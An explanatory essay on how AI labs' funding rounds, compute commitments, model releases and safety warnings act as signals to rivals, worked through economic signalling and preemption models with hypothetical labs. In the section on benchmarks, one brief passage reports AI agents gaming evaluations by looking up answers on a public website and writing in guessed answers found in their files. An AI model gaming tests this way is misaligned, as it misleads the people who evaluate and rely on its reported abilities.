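# Funding and Capability Announcements as Signals in AI Competition

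## What AI companies announce and who listens

A small number of companies, known in the industry as labs, build the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google, Meta and several Chinese firms compete with them. All of them announce how much money they have raised, what data centres they plan to fill and what their latest models can do, and their rivals read these announcements. A lab that learns of a competitor's success might decide it has lost and put its money elsewhere, or it might speed up.

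*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper on AI competition, reviews economic research from the 1980s on firms that race for a new technology while watching each other's progress. That research covers both followers who become discouraged and followers who overtake the leader.

An announcement is a deliberate public statement by a company about money it has raised, spending it plans, a model, a research result or a danger it has found. A rival can learn from it how much money the company has, what the company intends to do, how far its research has progressed, or how large the potential rewards are. Few announcements provide information on all four.

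### Five kinds of announcement

In a funding round, a company raises money from investors, usually by selling them shares at a price that implies a value for the whole company. OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). If the investors received shares at that price, they bought about 0.9% of the company. A rival can infer that OpenAI can finance a very large project while giving up little ownership, and that some investors think success would be worth more than a trillion dollars. The rival can learn almost nothing from these figures about how good OpenAI's next model is. Reuters relied on a single source, and a leak is not strictly an announcement, although someone may have leaked the figures on purpose.

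"Compute" means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A compute commitment is a promise to buy, lease or build it. It can be anything from a letter of intent, which either side can drop, to a contract that nobody can cancel. The sums in the Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, made such announcements famous. Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, appeared in October 2026 and contained both plans and obligations. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported the plans, which included building Anthropic's own data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers billions, while its customers can leave at any time. Rivals can learn Anthropic's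 intentions from the plans, but the obligations are better evidence of how much demand it expects, because it owes the money even if the demand doesn't come.

Compute commitments also affect what is left for everyone else. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an investor's essay on big cloud companies' spending, expresses this worry: "If you don't acquire land, power and labor now, someone else will."

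A model release makes a new model available to customers, while a preview shows it to a few of them or to the public before general sale. Rivals learn about progress most directly from releases, because they can buy access and run their own tests. They could even download R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. Useful knowledge that a rival gains in this way is called a spillover. But a company already has a model's capabilities before it releases the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether labs could agree to slow down, includes a lag between when a lab gains a capability and when others can observe it. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a lab can build before its rival can respond. A rival that tests a new model therefore still has to guess how far the developer has advanced since building it.

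Research results include scientific papers, mathematical proofs and scores on standard tests. Rivals often learn from them only that something is possible, which can be very useful to a rival that was unsure whether to try. For example, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody outside the company had made a breakthrough.

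The last kind of announcement is a warning about a dangerous capability. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The card was 244 pages long, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Anyone who believed the warning also had to believe that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

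### The audiences

Companies usually write announcements for people other than their rivals. Investors want to know whether their money is safe, and customers want to know what they can buy and at what price. Researchers looking for a job may prefer the lab with the most chips or the best recent results. Governments decide what a company may sell and to whom. Warnings are also meant for the people who must fix the software.

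Some of these audiences leave the sender little choice. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. Anthropic published the notice under a US securities rule and addressed it to the capital market, but OpenAI could read it too, and so had nearly five months' notice that its competitor might soon be raising money from the general public. Governments can respond to an announcement with restrictions. At the end of June 2026, the US Department of Commerce lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose abilities had caused security concerns, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A lab that describes its model as powerful has to consider how regulators will react, as well as competitors.

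A rival's reaction to an announcement can therefore be a side effect. A lab may know that its funding news will spur a competitor and publish it anyway, because attracting investors or recruits matters more to it than avoiding that reaction.

The mix of audiences also affects what a rival can believe. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a sender who makes free, uncheckable claims to two listeners at once. One of its examples is a firm heard by both the capital market and a possible competitor. Honest public statements are possible only if, in every situation the firm might be in, the sum of its gain from investors knowing the truth and its gain from the competitor knowing the truth is at least zero.

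Invented numbers illustrate the condition. When the firm's prospects are good, it wants both investors and its competitor to know. When they are poor, suppose it gains $4 million if investors know, because it avoids debts it could not repay, and loses $3 million if the competitor knows, because the competitor then enters the market. Admitting poor prospects in public leaves the firm $1 million better off, so it does, and the competitor learns something it could not have trusted the firm to tell it in private. If the competitor's entry instead costs the firm $6 million, a public admission leaves the firm $2 million worse off. It would then claim good prospects whatever the truth, and neither investors nor the competitor would believe its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call the first case discipline and the second subversion.

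Competitors may also learn little about a company's strength from its funding deals. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, modelled a firm whose financing contract is visible to both the capital market and a competitor. In their model, strong and weak firms often choose the same kind of contract. When they do, the competitor cannot tell from the contract which kind of firm it faces.

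### Two labs and one contract

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, are competing for a customer who will pay $100 million to whichever first delivers a certain model. Birch can quit at no cost, keep to its planned pace for another $20 million, or rush for $50 million. Its chance of winning depends on how close Alder is to finishing, which only Alder knows. The table gives Birch's expected profit in millions of dollars, with its chance of winning in brackets.

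| Alder's model is | Birch quits | Birch keeps its pace | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a year away | 0 | 50 (70%) | 40 (90%) |
| six months away | 0 | 10 (30%) | 30 (80%) |
| one month away | 0 | −15 (5%) | −30 (20%) |

A firm's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. Birch's best response is to keep its pace in the top row, to rush in the middle row and to quit in the bottom row. If Birch has heard nothing and puts the chances of the three cases at 60%, 30% and 10%, keeping its pace is worth 31.5 on average and rushing is worth 30, so it keeps its pace.

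If Birch now learns that Alder is six months away, it rushes, but if it learns that Alder is one month away, it quits. The first response is escalation, in which a rival spends more or moves faster because of what it learned. The second is deterrence, which also covers a rival that only slows down or spends less. Both pieces of news are good news about Alder, but they have opposite effects because Birch can still catch up in the first case and can't in the second. A lead that a rival can close by speeding up is a contestable lead. Ding's model of warnings makes the same distinction. In that model, news of the sender's progress makes speeding up more attractive to the rival while the market is still open, and less attractive once the lead is out of reach.

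A signal is an observable act from which others infer something that the sender knows and they do not. If a company hires forty salespeople, a competitor might draw conclusions from that, whether or not the company wanted it to. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a 2023 brief that AI companies and governments can also send signals unintentionally.

Alder's chief executive might also just post that the model is a month away. That is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make for free and break without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* against dismissing all such talk, because a speaker whose interests match the listener's has no reason to lie. They suggest that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Alder would like Birch to quit whether the model is a month or a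 year away, so the post should influence Birch very little.

A costly signal is an act that a weak or insincere sender would find too expensive to copy. Suppose a lab called Alder wants its rival Birch to drop out, and signs a contract to pay for customer-serving computers from next month on. If Alder's model is nearly ready, customers will cover the bill. If the model is a year away, Alder will pay for eleven months of idle machines. A lab that far from release will not sign if the idle machines cost more than Birch's exit is worth to it, so Birch has good reason to take the contract seriously.

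Finally, instead of trying to persuade anyone, Alder might deliver a rougher model early and take the $100 million before Birch is ready. Moving early to take a prize or position before a rival does is called preemption. Buying the only site with enough electricity would be another example. An announcement can report a preemptive move, but most of the effect comes from the move itself, because Birch would have to react to it however it found out.

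### Compared with silence

The question can now be put exactly. Call Birch's later effort after an announcement *E(announce)*, and the effort it would have made over the same period had Alder stayed silent *E(silence)*. The effect of the announcement is

*E(announce) − E(silence)*.

An announcement's effect is the change it causes in a rival's spending, where an increase counts as escalation and a decrease as deterrence. In the example, Birch spends $20 million if Alder announces nothing. Convincing news that Alder is six months away raises that to $50 million, an effect of plus $30 million. Convincing news that Alder is one month away lowers it to zero, an effect of minus $20 million.

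Comparing Birch's spending before and after Alder's announcement can give the wrong idea of the announcement's effect. Suppose Birch spent $20 million last year and would have spent $60 million this year because of a delivery of new chips, but Alder's announcement persuaded it to stop at $50 million. An observer would see spending rise by $30 million after the announcement and call it escalation, even though Birch spent $10 million less than it would have without the announcement.

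The comparison also holds Alder's actual progress fixed. Its model exists whether or not Alder announces it, and Birch will eventually encounter it. The announcement changes when Birch finds out and how sure it is. If Birch expects Alder to publish good news whenever it has any, it will take a year without announcements as a sign that there was none, and its effort under silence already reflects that.

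"Effort" can mean money, staff, compute or speed, and one can increase without the others. A lab that launches a finished model three weeks earlier than planned has moved faster but has not necessarily spent more on research.

### Why the effect is hard to see

An announcement's effect on a rival is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same rival without the announcement, and most of what drives a lab's effort is unrelated to any single piece of news. Labs share many customers and chip suppliers and read the same research. When demand jumps or a new generation of chips arrives, they all spend more at about the same time, so each can appear to be responding to the others. Sequoia Capital's essay describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as locked in an escalation in which each company's step gives the next a motive to follow, and it also says that optimism about AI drives their spending.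 Both explanations are plausible, and spending totals alone are not enough to tell them apart.

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, treats the timing as a sign of the two labs' rivalry, which it may well be. But both labs were aiming at businesses that had become careful about their AI bills, and both faced cheap models from elsewhere. At most, one lab could have moved its release date or changed its prices in response to the other, since a few hours is far too short to build a model.

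Announcement dates can mislead about who reacted to whom, because companies choose them. If Alder hears that Birch will launch on Thursday and announces something on Wednesday, Birch may appear to be responding to Alder, when Alder was responding to Birch. Rivals may also know the news before it is announced. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem followed rumours, so a formal publication date would be the wrong starting point for timing its reaction.

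The same doubt applies to the Mythos warning. Shortly after it, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work, but the programme had been running since February, so the expansion may not have been a response. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two companies, but that rivalry also involves products, prices, hiring and personal hostility, so the claim does not isolate the effect of announcements.

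The stock market's reaction to an announcement is the easiest to measure, because share prices are public every trading day, while labs seldom publish their training schedules. A fall in a competitor's shares after a rival's announcement is evidence of what investors now expect, but the competitor's managers may have changed nothing.

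## What makes an announcement believable

Strong and weak labs both want to look strong, because that brings cheaper capital and better recruits and might discourage competitors. So an announcement is good evidence of strength only if a weak lab would have found it hard to make.

### Costs that a weak lab cannot bear

The standard account comes from a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Some workers in the model produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring them. Workers can buy education, which in this example does not affect their output. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money.

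Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers would spend *y* to reach it, so they won't if *y* is more than 1. More productive workers would spend only *y*/2, so they will if *y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which the two kinds of worker act differently and the employer can tell them apart. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be true, so it has no reason to change what it pays.

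Education works as a signal only because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive education was. The signal can also leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody buys education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When education separates them, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 minus the cost of their education, which is also less than 1.5. No worker can get back to 1.5 by skipping education, because the employer would assume that worker was less productive.

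The same reasoning applies to a lab that announces a compute commitment. Suppose that being believed strong is worth 10 to any lab, and that a commitment of size *x* costs a strong lab 0.2*x*, because its customers will cover most of the bill, and a weak lab 0.5*x*, because many of its machines will stand idle. A weak lab will not copy the commitment if 0.5*x* is at least 10, so *x* has to be at least 20. A strong lab will make the commitment as long as 0.2*x* is no more than 10, so *x* can be at most 50. Any commitment from 20 to 50 therefore distinguishes a strong lab from a weak one. The smallest costs the strong lab 4 and leaves it with a gain of 6.

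If capital becomes easy to raise, investors may absorb more of a weak lab's losses. The lab can also rent out the machines it doesn't need if demand for chips is high. Both reduce what the commitment costs the lab.

| Cost to a weak lab | Smallest commitment it won't copy | Largest commitment a strong lab will make | Strong lab's gain at the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*x* | 20 | 50 | 6 |
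| 0.25*x* | 40 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.2*x* | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row the two labs have identical costs, so a commitment of any size is equally worthwhile for both and can't distinguish them. In the middle row a commitment can still distinguish them, but one of 30, which would have convinced a rival before the boom, is no longer enough. A weak lab could make that commitment and be believed strong at a cost of only 7.5. Rivals should therefore learn less from funding news in a boom than from the same news when money is tight.

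Some booms do less damage to the signal. If easy capital halves both labs' costs, or doubles the value of being believed strong, commitments can still separate strong labs from weak ones, but the range that does so moves from 20–50 to 40–100. When headline sums double, a rival may only be seeing that labs must commit more to be believed, with no change in how strong they are.

The example also assumes that a weak lab would pay its bills. If it would go bankrupt after losing 6, it can never lose more than 6, and it gains by signing a commitment of any size. Only the supplier can then prevent this, by refusing to deal with a lab it doesn't trust. The announcement's credibility therefore depends partly on the supplier's judgement and on any reason the supplier might have to be generous.

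### Paying now, paying later and paying for a broken promise

Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but labs make announcements often, so they can also stake their reputations on a promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways that leaders can make a threat of war believable. They can sink costs, which means spending money they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a public threat that their own voters will punish them for abandoning. Tying hands carries a penalty only if the leader breaks the promise.

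In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two types of signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two properties gives four types, illustrated here by a lab that announces a data centre.

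| | The lab pays whatever it does next | The cost depends on what the lab does next |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: a fee to reserve land, which nobody refunds | Reducible cost: power equipment bought early, which pays for itself only if the lab builds |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: years of rent under a contract that the lab cannot cancel | Tied hands: embarrassment if the lab drops a project it promised in public |

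Real announcements usually mix the four kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost, but when the United States announces the base, it has not yet paid for any of it. The same is true when a lab announces a data centre, so a rival should ask whether the lab could still back out. Quek points out that if the sender could stop paying, an instalment cost may need to be backed by something that ties the sender's hands, such as a penalty for leaving early.

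Reducible costs, unlike sunk costs, affect a lab's later behaviour as well as revealing its intentions. A lab that has already bought its electrical transformers will find it cheaper to continue than it would have been to start.

Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened to go to war over territory, and that its signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

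| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost raised credibility only for reducible-cost signals, and the small drops in the table for sunk, tied-hands and instalment signals could be chance. A large cost clearly raised credibility for every type except instalment costs, where the difference from a costless signal was not statistically significant. The table's rows can't be compared with each other because each type had its own wording, even at zero cost. The participants were members of the public reading about imaginary countries, whereas the people who judge a lab's announcement are its competitors' managers, who have money at stake.

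These ratings measure belief, which may not change what people do. In an earlier experiment that Quek summarises, participants played a game for real payoffs. Senders given a strong motive to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the costly signal as with it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They conclude that a promise can reassure only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. They also observe that intentions can change when the people in charge change. Both points apply to companies' promises. If a lab gains 10 from looking six months ahead of a competitor and loses 1 in embarrassment from missing an announced date, the date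 is poor evidence of when it will deliver.

For a promise to be believable, outsiders also have to be able to tell whether the company has kept it. Otherwise the company risks little reputation by making it. Several AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated some of their safety frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. For others, it recorded that the framework was public but the extent of implementation was unclear.

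### CSET's examples from AI companies

CSET, the Georgetown centre, applied Quek's four types of costly signal to AI in its 2023 brief. The brief defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) suggests signals of each type that companies could send. They could tie their hands by releasing information about their models' training data, performance and dangerous capabilities. They could sink costs in testing facilities, accept instalment costs by committing to monitor incidents in real time, and take on reducible costs by publishing impact assessments and internal audit results. Some of these steps would require little sacrifice, such as publishing a flattering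 audit, and readers would learn more from whether outsiders could check the audit.

The brief also compares the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. CSET judged the delay the more successful signal of a commitment to safety, and classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

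Spence's condition poses a problem for this example, because a lab with a good model loses sales by holding it back, while a lab with a poor model or none loses nothing by claiming to hold back a good one. Outsiders could take Anthropic's delay seriously only once they could use Claude and see roughly what Anthropic had withheld. By then the delay was over, and rivals had missed the chance to respond during it.

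Most of CSET's examples concern whether a company is responsible. A competitor deciding whether to speed up cares more about whether the company is strong, and evidence of one may reveal nothing about the other. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may weigh losses differently from governments. A minister may fear losing votes, while a lab may fear losing customers or staff. A competitor who misjudges which loss matters will misread the signal.

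### When free statements can still inform

If a speaker loses nothing by making a statement, a listener has to judge it by the speaker's motives. Farrell and Rabin's argument for taking some cheap talk seriously depends on the speaker and listener sharing interests, which they can do to varying degrees. A speaker can reveal everything when their interests coincide, but the listener learns nothing useful when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

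*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. The speaker reveals, in effect, only a range in which the truth lies. To see why, suppose that Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical labs, both want to avoid launching in the same week. Alder's model is anywhere from zero to twelve months away, with every date equally likely, and only Alder knows the date. Birch wants an accurate estimate. Alder wants Birch's estimate to be one month too early, so that Birch leaves it a little more room. Each lab's loss is the square of the gap between Birch's estimate and the estimate that lab wants, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

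If Birch believed exact dates, Alder would always name a date one month too early. Birch would learn to add a month, and Alder would then have a reason to subtract two. Exact dates therefore can't stay informative, but two vague phrases can. Suppose "soon" means within eight months, so Birch guesses four, and "not soon" means eight to twelve months, so Birch guesses ten.

Suppose Birch guesses four months when Alder says "soon" and ten when Alder says "not soon", and Alder wants Birch's guess to be one month too low. If Alder is nine months away, it wants Birch to guess eight, which is closer to ten than to four, so it says "not soon". If it is seven months away, it wants Birch to guess six, which is closer to four, so it says "soon". At exactly eight months, the two phrases suit it equally well. Alder never gains by lying, and Birch learns something, though much less than Alder knows. If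 Alder wanted Birch's guess to be three or more months too low, it would say "soon" in every case and Birch would learn nothing.

A lab's "in the coming weeks" can be honest and vague for the same reason. This depends on the labs wanting nearly the same thing, which is unlikely when they are competing for a single customer. Having investors in the audience can make a public statement more or less honest, as in Farrell and Gibbons' model of two audiences.

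### Claims that others can check

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end are statements the audience can verify, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In between, the sender can lie, but at a cost. Securities filings belong in this middle range because investors and regulators can sue a company over a false statement of fact.

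A claim that others can check doesn't need to be expensive to be believable. If anyone can download a model and run it, a weak lab cannot pass off a poor model as a good one, however much it spends. It can only choose whether to publish, so rivals have a reason to notice when a lab doesn't.

Suppose a lab's model has scored 30, 50, 70 or 90 on a test that outsiders can repeat, each score being equally likely, and the lab wants to look strong. If labs always kept quiet, rivals would guess the average, 60, so a lab with 70 or 90 would gain by publishing. Silence would then mean a score of 30 or 50, and rivals would guess 40, so a lab with 50 would publish too. Only a lab with 30 would stay silent, so rivals could infer its score.

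This reasoning works only if rivals know that the lab has a score to publish. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the lab never ran the test, and that rivals' best guess for an untested lab is still 60. Labs that scored 30 or 50 can then pass for untested labs by staying silent. Rivals guess about 53 for a silent lab, so neither would gain by revealing its score. A lab might also keep a good result secret because publishing it would help competitors or alarm a regulator.

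Labs compare their models on standard tests called benchmarks. Individual scores can be checked, but accurate scores can still mislead if a lab publishes only the favorable ones. Suppose a lab's model is exactly as good as its rival's, so that each comparison is a coin toss. If the lab runs twenty independent tests, it has a better than 99% chance of beating the rival on at least five, and it can publish five wins and leave out the rest. If it had named five tests in advance, its chance of winning all of them would have been about 3%. The scores alone don't show whether the lab chose the tests before or after seeing the results.

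Scores can also overstate what a model can do. *Agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with internet access. *AI 139 The Overreach Machines*, a newsletter issue, quotes researchers who found agents looking up a benchmark on a public website instead of solving its tasks. Other agents searched the files they had been given and wrote in guessed answers. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show, and how the signal changes once people know that others rely on it. Once customers choose models by a score, labs have a reason to raise the score even without improving the model.

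### Grading AI announcements

The table ranks eight kinds of announcement by how much a lab stands to lose if its claim is wrong, from least to most. If a claim of either of the last two kinds were wrong, others would almost certainly find out.

| Announcement | Cost of being wrong | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Headline spending total | Some embarrassment | How large the lab would like to be |
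| Letter of intent | Very little, since either side can leave | The two sides are negotiating |
| Selected benchmark scores | Embarrassment if others repeat the tests | The model can reach these scores under the lab's conditions |
| Closed funding round | Possible lawsuits from misled investors | The lab has this money to spend |
| Securities filing | Legal penalties for false statements of fact | The lab's debts and contracts on a given date |
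| Take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment, less what the lab can recover | How much demand the lab expects, or how much risk its supplier accepts |
| Public model access | Users find out by trying the model | What the released model can do |
| Machine-checked proof | Anyone can rerun the check and see it fail | The lab has a valid proof of the stated theorem |

A headline total often combines money already spent, binding commitments and options. Suppose a lab announces computing capacity worth 100. It has paid for 10, must pay for another 30 under a take-or-pay contract even if it doesn't use the capacity, and has an option to buy the remaining 60. If its plans fail during a boom, it loses the 10 it has paid, but it might rent out the contracted capacity for 80% of the price and lose 6 of the 30. It then has 16 at risk, so a rival who judges its resolve by the announced 100 will overestimate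 it by a factor of about six. If nobody wanted the spare capacity, the lab would have 40 at risk under the same contract.

Filings are most reliable about existing facts. A company can be held accountable for the accuracy of the debts it lists, but it can describe a plan accurately and abandon it a few months later.

A preview with restricted access is much harder to judge than a model that anyone can use. Most readers of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview could not use the model, but a software company that received a report of a flaw in its own code could check that report. Rivals may therefore have good reason to believe the same announcement to different degrees.

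Mathematical results show how much checking matters. Drew (2026), in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*, recalls a mathematical "discovery" made with ChatGPT that critics debunked in autumn 2025. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem because a program has verified every step, but readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the headline claims. They also can't tell from the proof how many other problems the lab failed to solve, how much computing it used or how much its mathematicians helped, all of which a rival would want to know when judging how far behind it is.

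### Whether a funding round reveals more than investors' opinions

A completed funding round arguably shows only what investors believe. They may never have seen the lab's unreleased models, and they can all be wrong.

A funding round is stronger evidence of a lab's quality when investors are more selective. If half of all labs are strong, and careful investors fund 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, a rival who sees a lab close a round should think it 80% likely to be strong. If investors in a boom fund 95% of strong labs and 85% of weak ones, the same news raises the probability only from 50% to about 53%. A long list of investors adds little evidence if most of them joined because a famous one did, since the list then reflects one judgement.

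A valuation can depend on very few people. When investors buy a very small share of a company, as in OpenAI's November 2026 round, the price reflects the views of those most eager to own it, because people who think the company is worth half as much don't buy.

The objection is weaker against the money itself. Once a round closes, the lab can use the money to hire people and buy chips, even if its investors were wrong about its research. Birch can see that Alder can now outbid it for a data centre without sharing the optimism of Alder's investors. But Birch still can't tell from the money how many months Alder has left.

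## How rivals respond to announced investment

Suppose Birch is convinced that Alder has the money, has signed a contract for the machines and will have to pay for them whatever happens. Whether Birch then retreats or spends more depends on how Alder's investment affects the return on Birch's own.

### Capacity that keeps a newcomer out

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can keep a newcomer out by holding enough capacity to make its entry unprofitable. Some of that capacity can sit idle as long as no one enters. The capacity deters entry partly because the firms can't undo the investment.

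A company's spare capacity should worry a newcomer only if the company would use all of it once the newcomer entered. Suppose Alder sells computing and Birch is considering entering the market. The price is 120 minus the number of units on sale. A unit of capacity costs 30 to build and nothing to run, and Birch would also have to pay 300 to set up its business.

Alder has built 56 units. If Birch expects Alder to sell all of them, Birch would do best to sell 17 units at a price of 47. It would then earn 289 after paying for its capacity, which is less than its set-up cost, so it stays out. But once Birch has entered, Alder does better by selling fewer than 56 units. When each firm does the best it can given what the other sells, Alder sells 50 units and Birch sells 20, at a price of 50. Alder leaves six units idle because selling them would lower the price of the other 50. Birch earns 400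 after paying for its capacity, which is enough to cover its set-up cost, so it should enter.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established firm's decisions before a newcomer enters affect what the newcomer expects to happen afterwards. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that Spence's idle capacity depended on a threat the firm would not carry out. Capacity can still deter entry, but only as much of it as the firm would use. Alder has already paid for its machines, so it sells 50 units after Birch enters, compared with 30 if it still had to pay for them. If Birch's set-up cost were 450 instead of 300, Alder could keep it out with capacity for 48 units, all of which it would use. Alder would have built capacity for 45 even without a possible competitor, so deterring Birch costs it very little.

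Rental markets weaken this deterrent. If Alder can rent out idle machines in another market for 24 each, every machine it uses against Birch costs it 24 in lost rent. It would then sell only 34 units after Birch entered, and Birch would earn 784. A large data centre therefore deters newcomers less when computing is scarce and easy to rent out than it does in a slump.

The theory also fits newcomers better than established labs. A lab that already has data centres and customers has paid its set-up costs, so a competitor's new capacity may reduce the lab's profits without driving it out. The established lab faces something like a new entry decision only when it has to pay for the next generation of models.

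### Investing early to avoid being second

A firm can also deter a rival by investing early. Huberts, Dawid and colleagues (2015) modelled an established firm and a newcomer that each choose when to invest and how much capacity to build. The established firm deterred the newcomer by investing first. But when neither firm is established, both can try to invest first.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyzes the race to invest first. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) describes a version in which the cost of investing falls over time, everyone can see when a firm invests, and the firm can't reverse its decision. Waiting saves money, but the first firm to invest has the market to itself until a second firm invests.

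Suppose Alder and Birch are equally good and the market will last twelve years. A firm earns 20 a year while it is the only one that has invested, and each earns 10 a year once both have. The firm that invests second does best to wait until year 6, when investing costs 44, and it makes a profit of 16. The table shows how the first firm's profit depends on when it invests.

| Year of first investment | Cost | First firm's profit |
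|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | −5 |
| 1 | 144 | 16 |
| 2 | 113 | 27 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | 72 | 28 |
| 5 | 56 | 24 |
| 6 | 44 | 16 |

If Alder could be sure of going first, it would wait until year 3 and make 30. But Birch would rather invest in year 2 and make 27 than go second and make 16, so Alder would have to invest before year 2. Each firm has the same reason to invest before the other until year 1, when going first and going second are both worth 16. One firm invests then and the other waits until year 6. Competition to be first has eliminated the advantage of being first, and the first firm has paid 144 for something that would have cost 90 in year 3. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization.

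In this race, an announced plan has a very different effect from a contract. Suppose Alder announces in year 0 that it intends to invest in year 3, but can still change its mind. If Birch invests in year 2, Alder will want to wait until year 6, so Birch still makes 27. Birch has only learned which date to beat. Now suppose Alder has signed a contract that forces it to invest in year 3 whatever Birch does. If Birch invests in year 2, it has the market to itself for only one year and loses 3 overall. It does better to wait until year 6, and Alder makes the full 30. Both firms would therefore want to be first to sign such a contract.

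Firms don't always race to invest. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if going first gains a firm little, both firms can hold back and invest together later. Going first might gain little for a company whose new product would mostly take sales from its own old one.

The race also depends on how cheaply firms can threaten each other. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a 1988 result by the economist David Mills, who found that the first firm keeps nearly all of a monopolist's profit if a credible threat to invest costs money. Such a threat costs money when a firm has to invest in steps spread over time. Birch would then have to pay for a first step just to make Alder hurry, and would lose that money if Alder went ahead anyway. Building a data centre involves several such steps, including buying land, arranging power and ordering chips. An announcement that Alder has completed the early steps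 might therefore keep Birch from starting.

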